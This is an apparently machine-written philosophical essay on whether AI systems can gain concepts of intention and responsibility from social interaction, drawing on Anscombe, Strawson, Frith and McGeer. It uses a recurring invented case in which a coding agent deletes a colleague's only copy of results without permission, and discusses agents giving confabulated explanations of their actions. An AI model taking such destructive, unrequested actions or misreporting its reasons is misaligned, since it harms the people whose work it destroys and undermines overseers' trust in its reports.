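# Whether AI systems can acquire a concept of intention and responsibility from social interaction

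## What it would mean for a machine to grasp intention and responsibility

People ask one another to explain their actions, accept some explanations and reject others, and give praise or blame based on the answers. These exchanges rely mostly on two concepts, intention and responsibility. An intention is the aim with which someone acts, and it answers the question of why they did it. A person is responsible for an action if they properly get the credit or blame for it and can be asked to answer for it. Some psychologists and philosophers hold that exchanging explanations creates our sense of being responsible agents, or at least the capacities behind it. That claim is now relevant to language models, which are neural networks that engineers train to predict text and usually train further on human or machine feedback. These models learn from an enormous written record of people explaining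 and judging actions, and they produce accounts of their own behaviour in the same vocabulary.

In an invented case, a developer asks a coding agent (a language model with tools for opening files and running commands) to repair a program. The tests keep failing because the disk is nearly full. The agent deletes a large file, which turns out to have held the only copy of a colleague's results. When the developer asks why, the agent replies, "To free space; I should have asked first."

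This would be a good answer from a human assistant, and most listeners would make many assumptions on hearing it. Each of those assumptions needs its own argument when the answer comes from a machine.

### Four questions about one reply

Does the system grasp the concept of intention? Does it have intentions? Does it experience itself as an agent? Is it responsible for the deletion?

Grasping a concept means being able to apply it to new cases, draw the right inferences from it and correct its misuse. A single apt reply is weak evidence of that, since the written record contains many similar ones. We would learn more by varying the case. Suppose an AI agent deletes a file containing a developer's results. In one variation, a colleague deletes the file by mistyping its name. In another, a scheduled script deletes it. In a third, the developer insists that the agent intended to destroy the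 results, when it had no sign that they were there. A system that sorts such cases correctly, and can explain what follows in each, grasps the concept at least in part.

A system that grasped the concept of intention would not necessarily have intentions, just as someone can understand what perfect pitch is without having it. Conversely, a cat stalking a bird has an aim but no concept of an aim.

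Having an intention also does not entail having any experience, including the sense of agency, which is the experience of causing an outcome through one's own action. A company can intend to close a factory, and its minutes will record the aim and the steps towards it. People may dispute whether the intention belongs to the company or only to its directors, but nobody would settle that dispute by checking whether the company feels anything.

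A toddler who knocks over a tower of blocks presumably does have the experience. Yet people generally take very young children to lack the powers that moral responsibility requires, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes. The entry also distinguishes moral from causal responsibility. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect has caused the explosion but may not be to blame for it. Nobody doubts that the coding agent caused the loss of the file, but people dispute whether it is morally responsible.

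### The question "Why?"

In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. She saw that this definition is nearly circular, because picking out the right sense of "Why?" requires already knowing what a reason for acting is. So she worked through cases, some of which appear in *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay from God and the Good Life. A man who says he knocked a cup off a table because he thought he saw a face at the window and jumped is giving a cause. A man who says he killed someone because "he killed my father" is giving a reason, although it too refers to an earlier event. A person who replies "I did not know I was doing that" denies that the question applies.

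An action can be intentional under some descriptions but not others. In Anscombe's well-known example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house to kill the people who live there. He is also contracting certain muscles and clicking out a rhythm with the pump. He can say why he is poisoning the household, but if asked why he is beating that rhythm, he may say he had not noticed. The same is true of the deletion. "To free space" explains why the agent deleted the file, but not why it destroyed a colleague's results. If nothing the agent had read showed what the file contained, the question of why it destroyed the results does not apply.

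Anscombe limited how far a speaker's word settles what they intend. A person cannot act in order to bring about a result while accepting that the act will not produce it. To apply this to an agent, suppose the developer points out, before the deletion, that the file is on a different disk, so deleting it will not free space where it is needed. An agent that was deleting the file to free space should drop the plan. If it accepts the correction, deletes the file anyway and gives the same reason afterwards, freeing space was not its intention, even if it explains itself fluently.

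She also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to look. The encyclopedia article *Intention* (Thompson, 1998) retells her example of this. A shopper carries a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he puts in the basket. If the basket doesn't match a list, the shopper changes the basket, while the detective changes his list. A self-explanation, which is a person's or system's account of why it acted as it did, can resemble either list. A coding agent can usually read a log of its own commands. If it produces the explanation "to free space" by finding a purpose that fits the log, it is in the detective's position, and an outsider with the same log could have written the same explanation.

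Not everyone accepts that intentional action is so closely tied to the question "Why?" People who drum their fingers on a table may say "no reason" when asked why. Anscombe thought the question still applied, just as "how much money is in your pocket?" applies to someone who has none. O'Brien argues in *Actions and questions* that the comparison is faulty, because "none" states a quantity, while someone who says "no reason" is correcting the questioner's mistaken assumption that something recommended the action. On her account, we ask adults for reasons because adults have certain rational capacities and normally use them when they act. If so, a machine's skill at answering "Why?" is at best a sign of such capacities, and it might be misleading.

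O'Brien allows that people may acquire the concept of intentional action only by asking for and giving reasons, a claim she mentions as one reading of Anscombe. Her objection doesn't rule this out, because the claim is about how people acquire the concept and could be true even if some intentional actions are done for no reason.

Donald Davidson pointed out in 1963 that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, divides Davidson's answer to this difficulty into two parts. A reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. It is the reason for which the person acted if the attitude and the belief caused the action. The same distinction applies to the agent's reply. The full disk gave the agent a reason to delete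 the file, but perhaps it had read instructions that included a clean-up command and would have run that command even on an empty disk. In that case, "to free space" was a reason the agent had, but not the reason it deleted the file. In a person, a sincere self-explanation that does not match what caused the action is called a confabulation.

Davidson himself saw that causation alone does not make an action intentional. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His wish caused the fall, but he did not drop the man intentionally. Similarly, an agent trying to free space could write a faulty script that deletes a file it should have kept. The cause has to work "in the right way", which Speaks points out is hard to specify.

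Anscombe denied that calling an action intentional mentions any extra feature present when the action happens. On Davidson's account, whether an explanation of an action is true depends on what caused the action. This difference matters more for machines than it did for people in 1963, because researchers can intervene on the causes inside a language model far more freely than on those inside a brain.

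### Blame, excuse and answerability

"I should have asked first" shifts the subject from intention to responsibility. Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, approached responsibility through the feelings people have in their dealings with one another. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you are likely to feel real resentment only if he acted out of contempt. Strawson used the term "reactive attitudes" for resentment, gratitude, guilt and similar responses to the good or ill will shown in an action.

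He then asked what makes us withdraw them. Some pleas excuse only the particular act, for example that he didn't know, that he was pushed, or that they left him no alternative. We can still resent him on another occasion. Other pleas exempt the person himself from such feelings, temporarily or permanently, such as that he's only a child or that he was acting under post-hypnotic suggestion. We tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards these people, and to think of managing, treating or training them. He wrote that we can talk and even negotiate with someone while taking this attitude, but can only pretend to reason with him.

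Someone who says "It had no way of knowing that this was the only copy" is making an ordinary excuse and treating the agent as a candidate for blame, whereas someone who says "It's only a program" is placing it outside the practice of blaming. Most developers would probably restrict the agent's permissions and move on, taking what Strawson called the objective attitude. That does not settle whether the agent is a candidate for blame, because, as Strawson observed, we can take the same attitude towards normal adults, as a matter of policy or to escape the strain of involvement.

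Strawson's conditions for asking forgiveness are harder for the machine to meet. To ask for forgiveness is partly to acknowledge that others could properly resent the attitude one showed, and partly to repudiate that attitude for the future. "I should have asked first" has the form of such a repudiation, but whether it is one depends on what the agent does the next time a disk fills up. A system that retains nothing between sessions may be unable to honour it.

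Responsibility may also be more than one thing. *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Shoemaker, 2011) argues for three distinct conceptions. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarizes his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, as holding that judgments of attributability evaluate an agent's character, judgments of answerability its judgment, and judgments of accountability its regard for others. Someone can be responsible in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose the coding agent deletes files without asking in session after session. Its carelessness would begin to look like a settled trait, and one might attribute the deletion to that trait. Answerability concerns whether the system can defend its judgment that the file was expendable. Accountability would require that the deletion showed too little regard for the colleague, which presupposes that the system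 can have regard for anyone.

Smith (2012), in a reply to Shoemaker, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, to be responsible for something is to be open in principle to a demand to justify it. Nobody is responsible for their height, because "Why are you so short?" can at most be a request for an explanation. Smith and Shoemaker disagree about a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer. Shoemaker thinks her care reflects who she is even though she has no reasons to offer for it. Smith replies that her reasons lie in the history she shares with her son. Applied to machines, Shoemaker's scheme allows a system to be responsible in a limited way, through attributability alone, whereas on Smith's a system is responsible only if it makes sense to demand a justification from it.

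Before language models, people had little occasion to ask whether something could give reasons without being responsible. As the forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* points out, people used the ability to give reasons as the check for responsibility, and language models reproduce that ability. A commenter there thinks the models lack several things, including the capacity to make amends, to bear a penalty and to go on existing as one coherent thing. In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney make the stronger claim that AI systems can only simulate giving reasons, because they lack consciousness. But the paper assumes that AI systems lack consciousness, and it does not argue that giving reasons requires conscious experience. It needs that argument because Smith's definition of answerability does not mention experience.

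### How a language model learns

A language model learns first by prediction. Engineers cut a vast body of text into short pieces, roughly words and parts of words. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the piece that did come next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. The procedure slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so that the penalty would have been smaller. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

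The training text includes novels, court judgments, apologies, advice columns and bug reports. Keeping track of what a character wanted and knew helps the network predict how that character will answer "why did you delete it?" At this stage, the network learns only from the written record. Nobody questions it about its own actions, because it has not taken any.

The next stage is training on feedback. Developers usually begin by having the network imitate example answers, which add to the written record it learns from. The network then generates its own answers, people or other models judge which are better, and the procedure makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. Developers also let the system practise tasks with tools and reward it for success, such as repairing a program so that it passes its tests. Taking part means learning from exchanges in which others question, correct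 or sanction the learner's own actions. Training on feedback meets part of this definition, because the corrections respond to the system's own output. But it usually involves no exchange, since nobody asks the system for its reasons and no excuse can change its score.

The deletion happens at the stage of use, when a surrounding program passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results as text. This stage looks most like human conversation, because a person does ask why, hears the answer and objects to it. Yet the model's weights usually don't change during use. The developer's rebuke influences the rest of the session because it is part of the text the model reads. After that, it lasts only if the system stores a note for later sessions or the company trains on the transcript. If a later model is trained to imitate the transcript, it learns from the rebuke as it does from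 any other written text.

### Where the views part

Four views differ on what such a system could acquire. The first, the social view, holds that exchanges about actions create the sense of agency or the capacities behind it. It includes the psychologist Chris Frith's claim that discussion creates the experience of responsibility, and the regulative view, on which talk of beliefs and intentions shapes minds to fit shared norms as well as describing them. A second view holds that the written record is enough, because it already contains the concepts in use. A third treats responsibility as a normative standing, a position in a social practice from which one can be bound, challenged, excused or sanctioned. The philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion as undertaking a commitment is an example. The fourth holds that neither talk nor status is enough unless the system has aims and stakes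 of its own.

The disagreement depends on three questions that evidence can help answer. The first is how much people learn these concepts from conversation, given that infants may understand aims before they can talk. The second is whether a speaker's explanation of their own actions has to be true, or whether a confabulated one can still commit them to acting differently next time. The third is whether taking part in an exchange teaches more than reading a record of one, so that the coding agent could learn something from the developer's objection that it could not have learned from other people's apologies.

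## The view that discussion creates the experience of responsibility

Chris Frith (2013), in *The psychology of volition*, argued that people come to experience themselves as responsible agents by discussing what they do. The common-sense view is the reverse, that people first feel responsible for their actions and then talk about them. If Frith is right, an AI system that learns from human talk about action may be learning from part of what produces this experience in people.

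His claim covers only part of what we call voluntary. Seen from outside, a voluntary action is one that the surroundings do not dictate, and many animals act in this way. A cockroach, for example, runs away from a puff of air at an angle that nobody can predict. He thinks humans differ from other species in this respect only by being more flexible. But he thinks only humans have the view from inside, which is the experience of causing an outcome and of having been able to do something else.

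### Weak signals and strong expectations

The argument starts from how little we notice about our own movements. *Action, agency and responsibility* (Frith, 2013) describes an experiment by Fourneret and Jeannerod in which volunteers moved a stylus across a tablet towards a target about 20 cm away. They could see a cursor but not their own arm. On some trials the cursor drifted 10 degrees to the right, so they had to move 10 degrees to the left to keep it straight. They made the correction without noticing it. When the experimenters asked them to repeat the movement they had just made, they moved straight ahead.

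His explanation is that the brain predicts the sensations a movement will cause, and we ignore sensations that match the prediction because they are uninformative. This is also why tickling yourself has so little effect. He suggests that we are mostly aware of what we intended and what happened. Some patients with damage to the right side of the brain insist that they can move a paralysed limb. On his account, they form the intention as usual but do not register the evidence that the limb stayed still, so they experience the movement as having happened.

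On this view, we infer our own agency, much as we infer the shape of an object from incomplete visual evidence. We combine faint signals, such as how easily we selected an action, with expectations about what we can cause. Because we do this without noticing, we can get it wrong. In an experiment by Wegner and Wheatley, participants believed they had moved a cursor to a place they had just been thinking about, when the experimenters' accomplice had moved it. People can also attribute their own actions to someone else. In facilitated communication, a helper detects slight movements in a disabled person's hand and turns them into key presses. Helpers have firmly believed that the answers came from the other person even when that person was an accomplice moving at random.

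Some of the expectations come from experience, such as learning what a button does by pressing it repeatedly. Others come from people, through instruction, discussion, praise and blame. According to Frith, these social influences can affect us because the signals are so weak. Discussion will not make the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion look equal, but our experience of agency seems easier to change. Frith (2012), in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, speculates that explicit metacognition, the ability to reflect on our mental processes and report them, begins as a blank slate and that we learn its content largely from discussions and stories.

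He concludes that animals have no experience of agency. They do have some of the signals, since mice prefer a lever that moves to one that does not, and monkeys will press a lever to turn on a light. But nobody has taught them to interpret these signals.

This step is weaker than the others because animals and infants may have the experience but be unable to tell us about it. Frith finds this unlikely because young children's reports and behaviour suggest that they experience their actions differently from adults. But children who had the same experience as adults and described it badly would also give different reports. His evidence is stronger support for the claim that the experience changes as children learn to talk about it than for the claim that it doesn't exist before then.

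### Regret, blame and the group

When people discuss an action, they usually discuss what else the person could have done, as in the typical complaint "You should have asked first." This adds the other half of the experience of responsibility, the sense that we could have acted differently. Frith cites the Greek philosopher Epicurus as a precursor. Epicurus held that we get the idea that we are causes by observing that people praise and blame human beings, including us. He traced the feeling of responsibility to two beliefs, that we caused the action and that we could have chosen differently. The second belief makes regret possible.

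A bidder who loses an auction is disappointed, but one who learns that a slightly higher bid would have won feels regret. People bid more when they know they will be told the winning bid if they lose, so the prospect of regret affects what they do. They also report less regret when a group of eight made the decision by majority vote, even if they voted with the majority.

In *What's the Use of Consciousness?* (2016), Frith and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger give regret a larger role. They propose that regret is how a group's standards get into an individual's picture of himself. A person who regrets something blames and punishes himself, as the group would otherwise do. Regret also requires him to think of himself as the same person who acted earlier and who will act again. He will then try to avoid future regret, which gives him a motive to respect the group's interests when nobody is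 watching.

Thinking about alternatives is not uniquely human. In Frith's example, a simple reinforcement learner that plays stone and loses to paper in stone–paper–scissors lowers its estimate of stone's value. A learner that considers alternatives also raises its estimate of scissors, which would have won. Monkeys learn in this second way too, and Frith accepts in his 2012 paper that humans differ from them here only in degree. The distinctly human ability would have to be putting the alternatives into words and arguing about them.

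He also explains why a society would want its members to feel responsible. In one kind of economic game, players can pay into a pool that benefits everyone, although each payment costs the player slightly more than it returns to him. Cooperation declines as some players take the benefit without paying, but it recovers if players can pay to fine each other. In a version that Frith and colleagues ran, participants punished players who contributed very little, but not if told that those players were following written instructions, even though the loss was the same. He infers that ideas of agency and responsibility help keep groups together by directing punishment at people who chose freely.

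The game is good evidence that people care whether others acted freely before they punish them. It is weaker evidence about the experience of responsibility, since the participants were judging other players and nobody measured what those players felt. It also doesn't show how people learned to distinguish free actions from unfree ones. Frith points out that a shared story about the causes of action can hold a group together even if it is inaccurate. That explains why the practice would last, but it doesn't show whether discussion produces the experience.

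### What the timing experiments measure

Psychologists can ask people whether they caused something, but *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* points out that the answers may reflect what participants think the experimenter wants to hear. Frith's experimental case relies on an indirect measure, which avoids some of this difficulty.

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, asked nine people to watch a clock hand that went round once every 2.56 seconds. The participants pressed a key whenever they chose, and a tone followed 250 milliseconds later. They reported where the hand was when they pressed the key in some blocks of trials, and when they heard the tone in others. In another condition, magnetic stimulation of the brain made a finger twitch, and the tone followed the twitch. As a control, the researchers moved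 the stimulator to a place on the head where it made a click but no twitch. They compared all these reports with reports of the same events occurring alone.

| Event before the tone | Shift in the event's perceived time | Shift in the tone's perceived time |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier |
| Twitch forced by magnetic stimulation | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later |
| Click without a twitch | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier |

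The voluntary key press and the tone seemed 61 milliseconds closer together than expected from the separate judgements, while the forced twitch and the tone seemed 58 milliseconds further apart. Haggard and colleagues called the first effect intentional binding. In a second experiment, with twelve students, the binding weakened as the delay between key press and tone grew. When participants knew what delay to expect, the tone seemed 97 milliseconds early after a delay of 250 milliseconds, but only 11 milliseconds early after a delay of 650 milliseconds.

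Frith treats binding as an objective marker of the experience of agency. If it is, an experiment that changes binding by telling people something would directly support his view. *When moving without volition* (Dogge, Schaap and colleagues, 2012) reports such an experiment. Participants judged the timing of an involuntary key press and a tone. Binding was stronger in those who had learned to consider themselves the cause of the tone than in those who had not. Because the key press was involuntary, the difference could not have come from their motor commands. Dogge and colleagues conclude that people can infer their agency after the event, from the sensation of the key press and the belief that they are the cause.

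Other researchers doubt that binding has much to do with intention. If a person sees one event cause another, the two may seem closer together in time even if nobody intended anything. To test this, experimenters have to keep the causal link but remove the intention. According to *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study*, binding occurs whenever cause and effect are linked, even in experiments that control for intention. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* adds that the early work had methodological shortcomings and that later studies found comparable binding without intended actions.

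The same paper uses the magnetic stimulation result to argue against the original interpretation. If intention pulls an action and its effect together, then removing the intention should stop the pull, but it is less clear why it would push them apart. An inference that the twitch did not cause the tone would explain the push. The reversal does not seem limited to one experiment, since *Awareness of somatic events associated with a voluntary action* reports another, with a passive movement in place of the voluntary action.

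The question is still open. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* attributes binding to control over when the effect happens, and suggests that binding could still contribute to the sense of agency by making an action and its effect seem closer together. Even if the critics are right that binding follows beliefs about causes, the result of Dogge and colleagues would still show that instructions can change how people perceive the link between their movement and what follows. But it would then concern only the first of Epicurus's two beliefs, that we ourselves were the cause. Someone who sneezes and knocks over a glass may be sure that he caused the accident without thinking that he could have done otherwise.

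It is also unclear what the experience is. Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2020), in *Social Agency as a continuum*, distinguish an unreflective feeling of agency from a considered judgement that one was the agent. Some studies find that the two are only weakly related, or not related at all, so discussion might change the judgement without changing the feeling. *Action and awareness of agency* (2010), a reply to Frith's earlier work, accepts that we experience our agency but denies that a distinctive kind of experience accompanies everything we control. On that view, discussion could not create such an experience, although it could still affect what we take ourselves to be doing.

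Silver and colleagues also cite evidence that people experience less agency when they inflict pain under orders than when they choose to. This evidence fits Frith's view fairly well, because an order changes who is answerable for the act but not the act itself. However, it does not show that the experience originally came from social life.

### Beliefs about the will

Frith also draws on two experiments about behaviour. Vohs and Schooler told one group of students that most scientists now regard free will as an illusion. These students then cheated more on an arithmetic test than students who had been told nothing about free will. Job and colleagues told some participants that hard mental work can leave people needing a rest, and others that it can energise them. After a strenuous task, the first group made more errors than the second on a Stroop test, which usually involves naming the ink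 colour of a word that spells a different colour.

Neither result should carry much weight here. Many well-known effects in this part of social psychology have proved hard to replicate, including the one Job and colleagues set out to reinterpret, that exerting willpower uses it up. Even if both results are sound, they show that a remark about free will or effort can change what people do shortly afterwards, but the studies did not measure the experience of responsibility. Frith himself expects such remarks to affect people differently, depending on what they think would happen if they lost control. A student who believes that only willpower keeps him honest may cheat when told he has none, while one who thinks people are decent by default may carry on as before.

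None of these experiments involved discussion. The participants received instructions or statements, and nobody argued with them. Frith's evidence about discussion comes from perception experiments that he ran with Bahrami and others, in which two people looked for a faint visual signal, gave separate answers and talked over their disagreements. If they were about equally good at the task, their joint answers were better than those of the better partner. By the second session of 128 trials, pairs that were never told whether they were right did as well as pairs that were told. Feedback without discussion produced no such gain.

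This is the best evidence in his papers that talking can improve on private experience. The pairs seem to have succeeded by developing a shared set of phrases for how confident they were, such as "almost sure" and "a little uncertain". But they were converging on a fact, whether a faint signal had appeared. When two people discuss why one of them deleted a file, they may agree on a story that is wrong. Frith admits in *The psychology of volition* that few studies had tested his proposal about responsibility. He also mentions the Mopan Maya of Central America, who reportedly punish accidental and deliberate harm alike, but nobody had measured binding among them.

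### Whether the argument is circular

A child seems unable to discuss why she did something unless she did it for a reason and understands the question. If so, intentions come before discussion, and discussion cannot create them.

On Frith's account, our aims do not come from discussion. A pigeon that pecks a disc because it expects food is already choosing by expected outcome, without any discussion. Discussion is supposed to add a way of interpreting such choices as one's own and as open to praise or blame.

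Frith describes an experiment on skilled typists that illustrates the difference. The experimenters secretly corrected some of the typists' errors on the screen and inserted others. The typists slowed down after their real errors but not after the inserted ones. Yet many of them accepted responsibility for the inserted errors and did not notice the corrections. Their typing and their explanations therefore relied on different records of what they had done. The monitoring that slowed their typing needs no conversation, so discussion could shape how people explain their actions without having to create that monitoring.

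It is harder to explain how the child comes to understand the question. Frith and Metzinger note that adults reward and punish children as if they were already responsible, so children grow up expecting others to hold them responsible. A child can therefore take part before she fully understands the practice, with the adult supplying what she lacks. They call the resulting expectation an "abstract prior", a very general assumption that guides how a person interprets everything else about herself. They credit the neuroscientist Wolf Singer with observing that if a child learns this expectation before she has lasting memories of her own life, it will seem to her that she always had it.

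This answer is reasonable, but if a learned sense of agency seems innate to the person who has it, we cannot find out by introspection whether it was learned. The account has to be tested on children. Frith accepts that infants react differently to deliberate and accidental acts before their first birthday, and they cannot have learned to do so by discussing anyone's reasons.

The first people who discussed their actions also cannot have learned to do so from adults. Frith suggests that the ability to share experiences came before language, which then developed as a tool for sharing them. Some capacity to reflect must therefore have existed before much discussion took place. This objection defeats the claim that discussion creates agency, but discussion may still teach people to experience themselves as answerable for what they do. They need aims, and probably some ability to recognise a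 deliberate act, before such discussion can begin.

### What a machine would need

Frith's papers do not apply this account to AI systems, so what follows is an inference from them. A machine that acquired a sense of responsibility the way he describes would need discussion to learn from, the ability to reason about alternatives, and signals of its own to interpret.

A language model has more discussion to learn from than any child, but it is less clear whether it is the right kind. Epicurus thought that we learn partly by observing how people treat others, and most of Frith's experiments changed people's behaviour by telling them something or giving them a text to read, so his evidence supports learning from written material more than his emphasis on discussion suggests. But participants in the experiment by Dogge and colleagues learned that they themselves were causing a tone. A coding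 agent that has read thousands of apologies for deleted files has learned when people apologise, but it would also have to learn to expect blame for its own deletions.

Reasoning about alternatives looks easier. The stone–paper–scissors learner that raises its estimate of scissors needs only a simple rule, a few lines of code. Regret in Frith's sense requires more, because it has to affect the next choice. The auction experiments suggest a test for the coding agent that said it should have asked first. To pass, the agent should be more likely to stop and ask before deleting another file if it can foresee finding out that the file was the only copy, including for kinds of file that nobody has yet complained about.

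The third requirement concerns evidence that people have when they interpret their own actions and that a bystander lacks, such as how easily a choice came to them. A language model might have something comparable in the probabilities behind its output. It may issue a delete command when that was nearly certain, or when asking for permission was almost as likely, and the log of commands would look the same in both cases.

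If the agent's later explanation depends on that difference, discussion could teach the agent to describe it well or badly, as the pairs in the visual task learned to describe their confidence. If the explanation depends only on the log, the agent is in the position of Anscombe's detective. Discussion could still improve its account of what happened, but that account would not interpret anything private to the agent. Researchers could test which is the case by producing the same log from a confident choice and from a nearly even one, and comparing the explanations.

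A machine might meet all of these conditions and still feel nothing. Frith and Metzinger would deny that such a machine could regret anything. They argue that only a conscious system represents some things as real and others as merely possible, and that only such a system can identify with the damage it has done strongly enough for regret to motivate it. They offer this theory of what consciousness is for as a proposal. Someone who thinks an unconscious system could also keep track of what is real or merely possible, and change its plans accordingly, has no reason to accept it.

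## The view that being called to account shapes the mind

Frith's account concerns how people experience their actions. Victoria McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, makes the bolder claim that people form the beliefs, desires and intentions behind those actions partly by answering to one another for them. On her view, a developer who asks an assistant why he deleted a file seeks information and also pushes the assistant to become someone who has defensible reasons for deleting files.

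She is arguing against what she calls the standard view of folk psychology. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by what people think and want, as when we say that Dr Jones darted into her office because she didn't want to talk to a colleague. The standard view treats this practice as a sort of amateur science, in which we try to discover the mental states that cause behaviour. Supporters of theory-theory think we do this by applying a rough theory of how minds work, while supporters of simulation theory think we imagine ourselves in the other person's situation and see what we would think and want. In both versions, the mental states already exist before we try to detect them.

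McGeer's alternative, which she calls the regulative view, is that folk psychology is mainly a way of forming our minds and keeping them in line with shared norms. She thinks we understand one another as well as we do because we have learned to think and act in ways other people can recognise.

### Chess as a model

Someone can learn the rules of chess from a book and still play badly. Playing well takes know-how, which comes in degrees. A beginner gains it through practice and other players' corrections. As her play improves, she starts to see what her opponents are trying to do, usually without working it out, and they start to see what she is trying to do.

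This mutual understanding breaks down when someone makes a nonsensical move. If an opponent moves a rook diagonally, the player objects rather than trying to work out which unusual rules he is following, and they sort out which of them has made a mistake.

McGeer draws three lessons from this. First, a player mainly needs the ability to regulate her own thought and action by the rules and strategies of the game, and this ability then helps her understand other players. Second, she needs some minimal skill, but being ready to learn from correction and to correct others matters more. Third, she always relies on others to keep her up to standard, even once she plays well.

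The norms of folk psychology are far more numerous than the rules of chess, and they vary between cultures. The core norms are evidential norms about what to believe given the evidence, evaluative norms about what to want, and executive norms about what to do given one's beliefs and desires. The coding agent from the invented case would break an evidential norm if it concluded from a file's size alone that nobody needed it, an evaluative norm if it cared about disk space but not at all about a colleague's work, and an executive norm if it deleted a file on one disk to free space on another.

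After this last mistake, an observer who only wanted to predict the agent would drop the hypothesis that it was trying to free space. Most developers would instead tell it that the file is on the wrong disk and expect it to change its plan. McGeer thinks we usually treat one another in this second way. For example, we get angry with hypocrites instead of only revising our estimate of what they really believe.

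Anger at hypocrites is good evidence that we want people to live up to what they say. But we have to work out what someone believes before we can call them a hypocrite, so regulating people and detecting their mental states depend on each other. She accepts that people do both and claims only that regulating is primary.

The norms also extend well beyond rationality. They cover when to feel grateful or jealous, and how long to look someone in the eye. Some are harmful, and she cites norms about gender and race. Being called to account can therefore make someone easier to understand without making them better.

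### People and animals outside the practice

One objection is that people are rational before anyone trains them. Children have to learn chess, but nobody has to teach them to reach for what they want. McGeer agrees and, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, says that any animal that behaves flexibly and survives must form roughly the beliefs its situation warrants and act on them in ways that meet its needs. But she distinguishes complying with a norm from regulating oneself by it. A squirrel that runs up a tree when a dog barks does what it ought to, but it has no idea that it ought to. People can state the norms, argue about what they require and adjust themselves accordingly, and she thinks this transforms the natural tendency they started with.

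Her example is the difference between desires and values. On her account, a value is a desire that we think we ought to have and try to live by, even when other desires are stronger. A squirrel has desires but no values in this sense, because it can't try to want better things.

Another objection is that we understand squirrels well, although they never joined our practice. McGeer replies that a squirrel complies with the core norms without knowing it, so we can predict what it will do by asking what it ought to believe and do. She adds that we understand the squirrel much less well than we understand Dr Jones, even though human behaviour is more complex. This comparison supports her less than it seems to, because Dr Jones belongs to our species and can tell us what she is thinking, and McGeer accepts that language explains some of the difference.

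McGeer has better evidence from cases of misunderstanding. We often misread the gestures of people from an unfamiliar culture. Autistic people often find other people hard to understand, and other people have just as much trouble understanding them. McGeer argues that the standard view cannot easily explain this second difficulty, because it assumes that non-autistic people have a working ability to detect mental states. But simulation theory can explain it. If I predict what you will do by imagining myself in your place, I will go wrong whenever your mind works differently from mine, and you will go wrong about me for the same reason. The mutual difficulty suggests that understanding depends on similarity, but it doesn't show that shared norms produced the similarity.

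Her replies to the two objections succeed, but her view has the same limit as Frith's, since a creature must have aims before it is called to account. Being called to account could still explain how the creature comes to have aims that it will defend or give up when challenged.

### Acting so as to make one's word true

We usually take people's word for what they think and intend. Philosophers call this first-person authority. The standard explanation is privileged access, meaning that each of us can detect our own mental states without watching our own behaviour.

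McGeer points out that even this explanation assumes that we can express some states directly. Suppose that to say you want coffee, you must first form a belief about your desire. If you could express that belief only by forming a further belief about it, you would need an endless series of beliefs. So there must be some state that you can express without first forming a belief about it, and she asks why that shouldn't be the desire itself. When someone asks whether you believe a bridge is safe, you normally think about the bridge, not about yourself. You make up your mind, or confirm what you had already decided, and your answer expresses the result.

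Likewise, someone who says "I intend to come" commits herself to coming as well as reporting something she has found in herself. She then acts to make the statement true. Tollefsen (2025), in *Shaping the Institutional Mind*, gives the example of telling a friend that she intends to go to the gym with him regularly. He now expects to see her there. If she doesn't turn up, he can ask for an explanation, and her explanation will create new expectations. The philosopher Kristin Andrews calls this process the "intentional spiral".

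According to McGeer, a speaker who misses one session keeps her authority if she can bring her words and actions back into line when others point out the mismatch. On this view, first-person authority is a skill that young children have yet to develop.

The account works well for intentions but less well for some other states. A man who says he isn't afraid of flying can board every plane he has booked and still be terrified. Later conduct also can't change what caused an earlier action. If the coding agent deleted the file only because it was following a copied clean-up command, always asking permission afterwards would not make it true that the agent deleted the file to free space. Asking can make "I will ask next time" true, because that statement is about future conduct.

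Whatever a coding agent writes during a session becomes part of the text it reads before issuing its next command, so announcing a plan can affect whether it carries the plan out. But it might follow the plan only because people in its training text usually do what they announce, which would be compliance in McGeer's sense. To count as regulating itself, the agent would also have to treat a mismatch between its words and its actions as a mistake to correct.

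### Holding people responsible early

McGeer also uses the regulative view to fill a gap in Strawson's account of responsibility. Strawson seems to have taken people's sensitivity to one another's resentment and gratitude as proof that they are responsible agents. Critics have complained that he didn't explain why being sensitive to resentment would show that someone has the abilities that responsibility requires.

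She answers that competent moral agents need only a minimal ability to do what moral norms require, along with a disposition to learn when others correct them. People who are sensitive to resentment have this disposition, so they are competent moral agents. Competent moral agents are responsible, which makes it fair to direct resentment and gratitude at them.

The sensitivity she has in mind involves an exchange in which one person resents what another has done, and the other offers an excuse, a justification or an apology. The first person's feelings then change depending on the reply. If the exchange ends in forgiveness, both have reaffirmed the norm. She thinks we need this support particularly for moral norms, because people often know what they should do but fail to do it through weakness of will.

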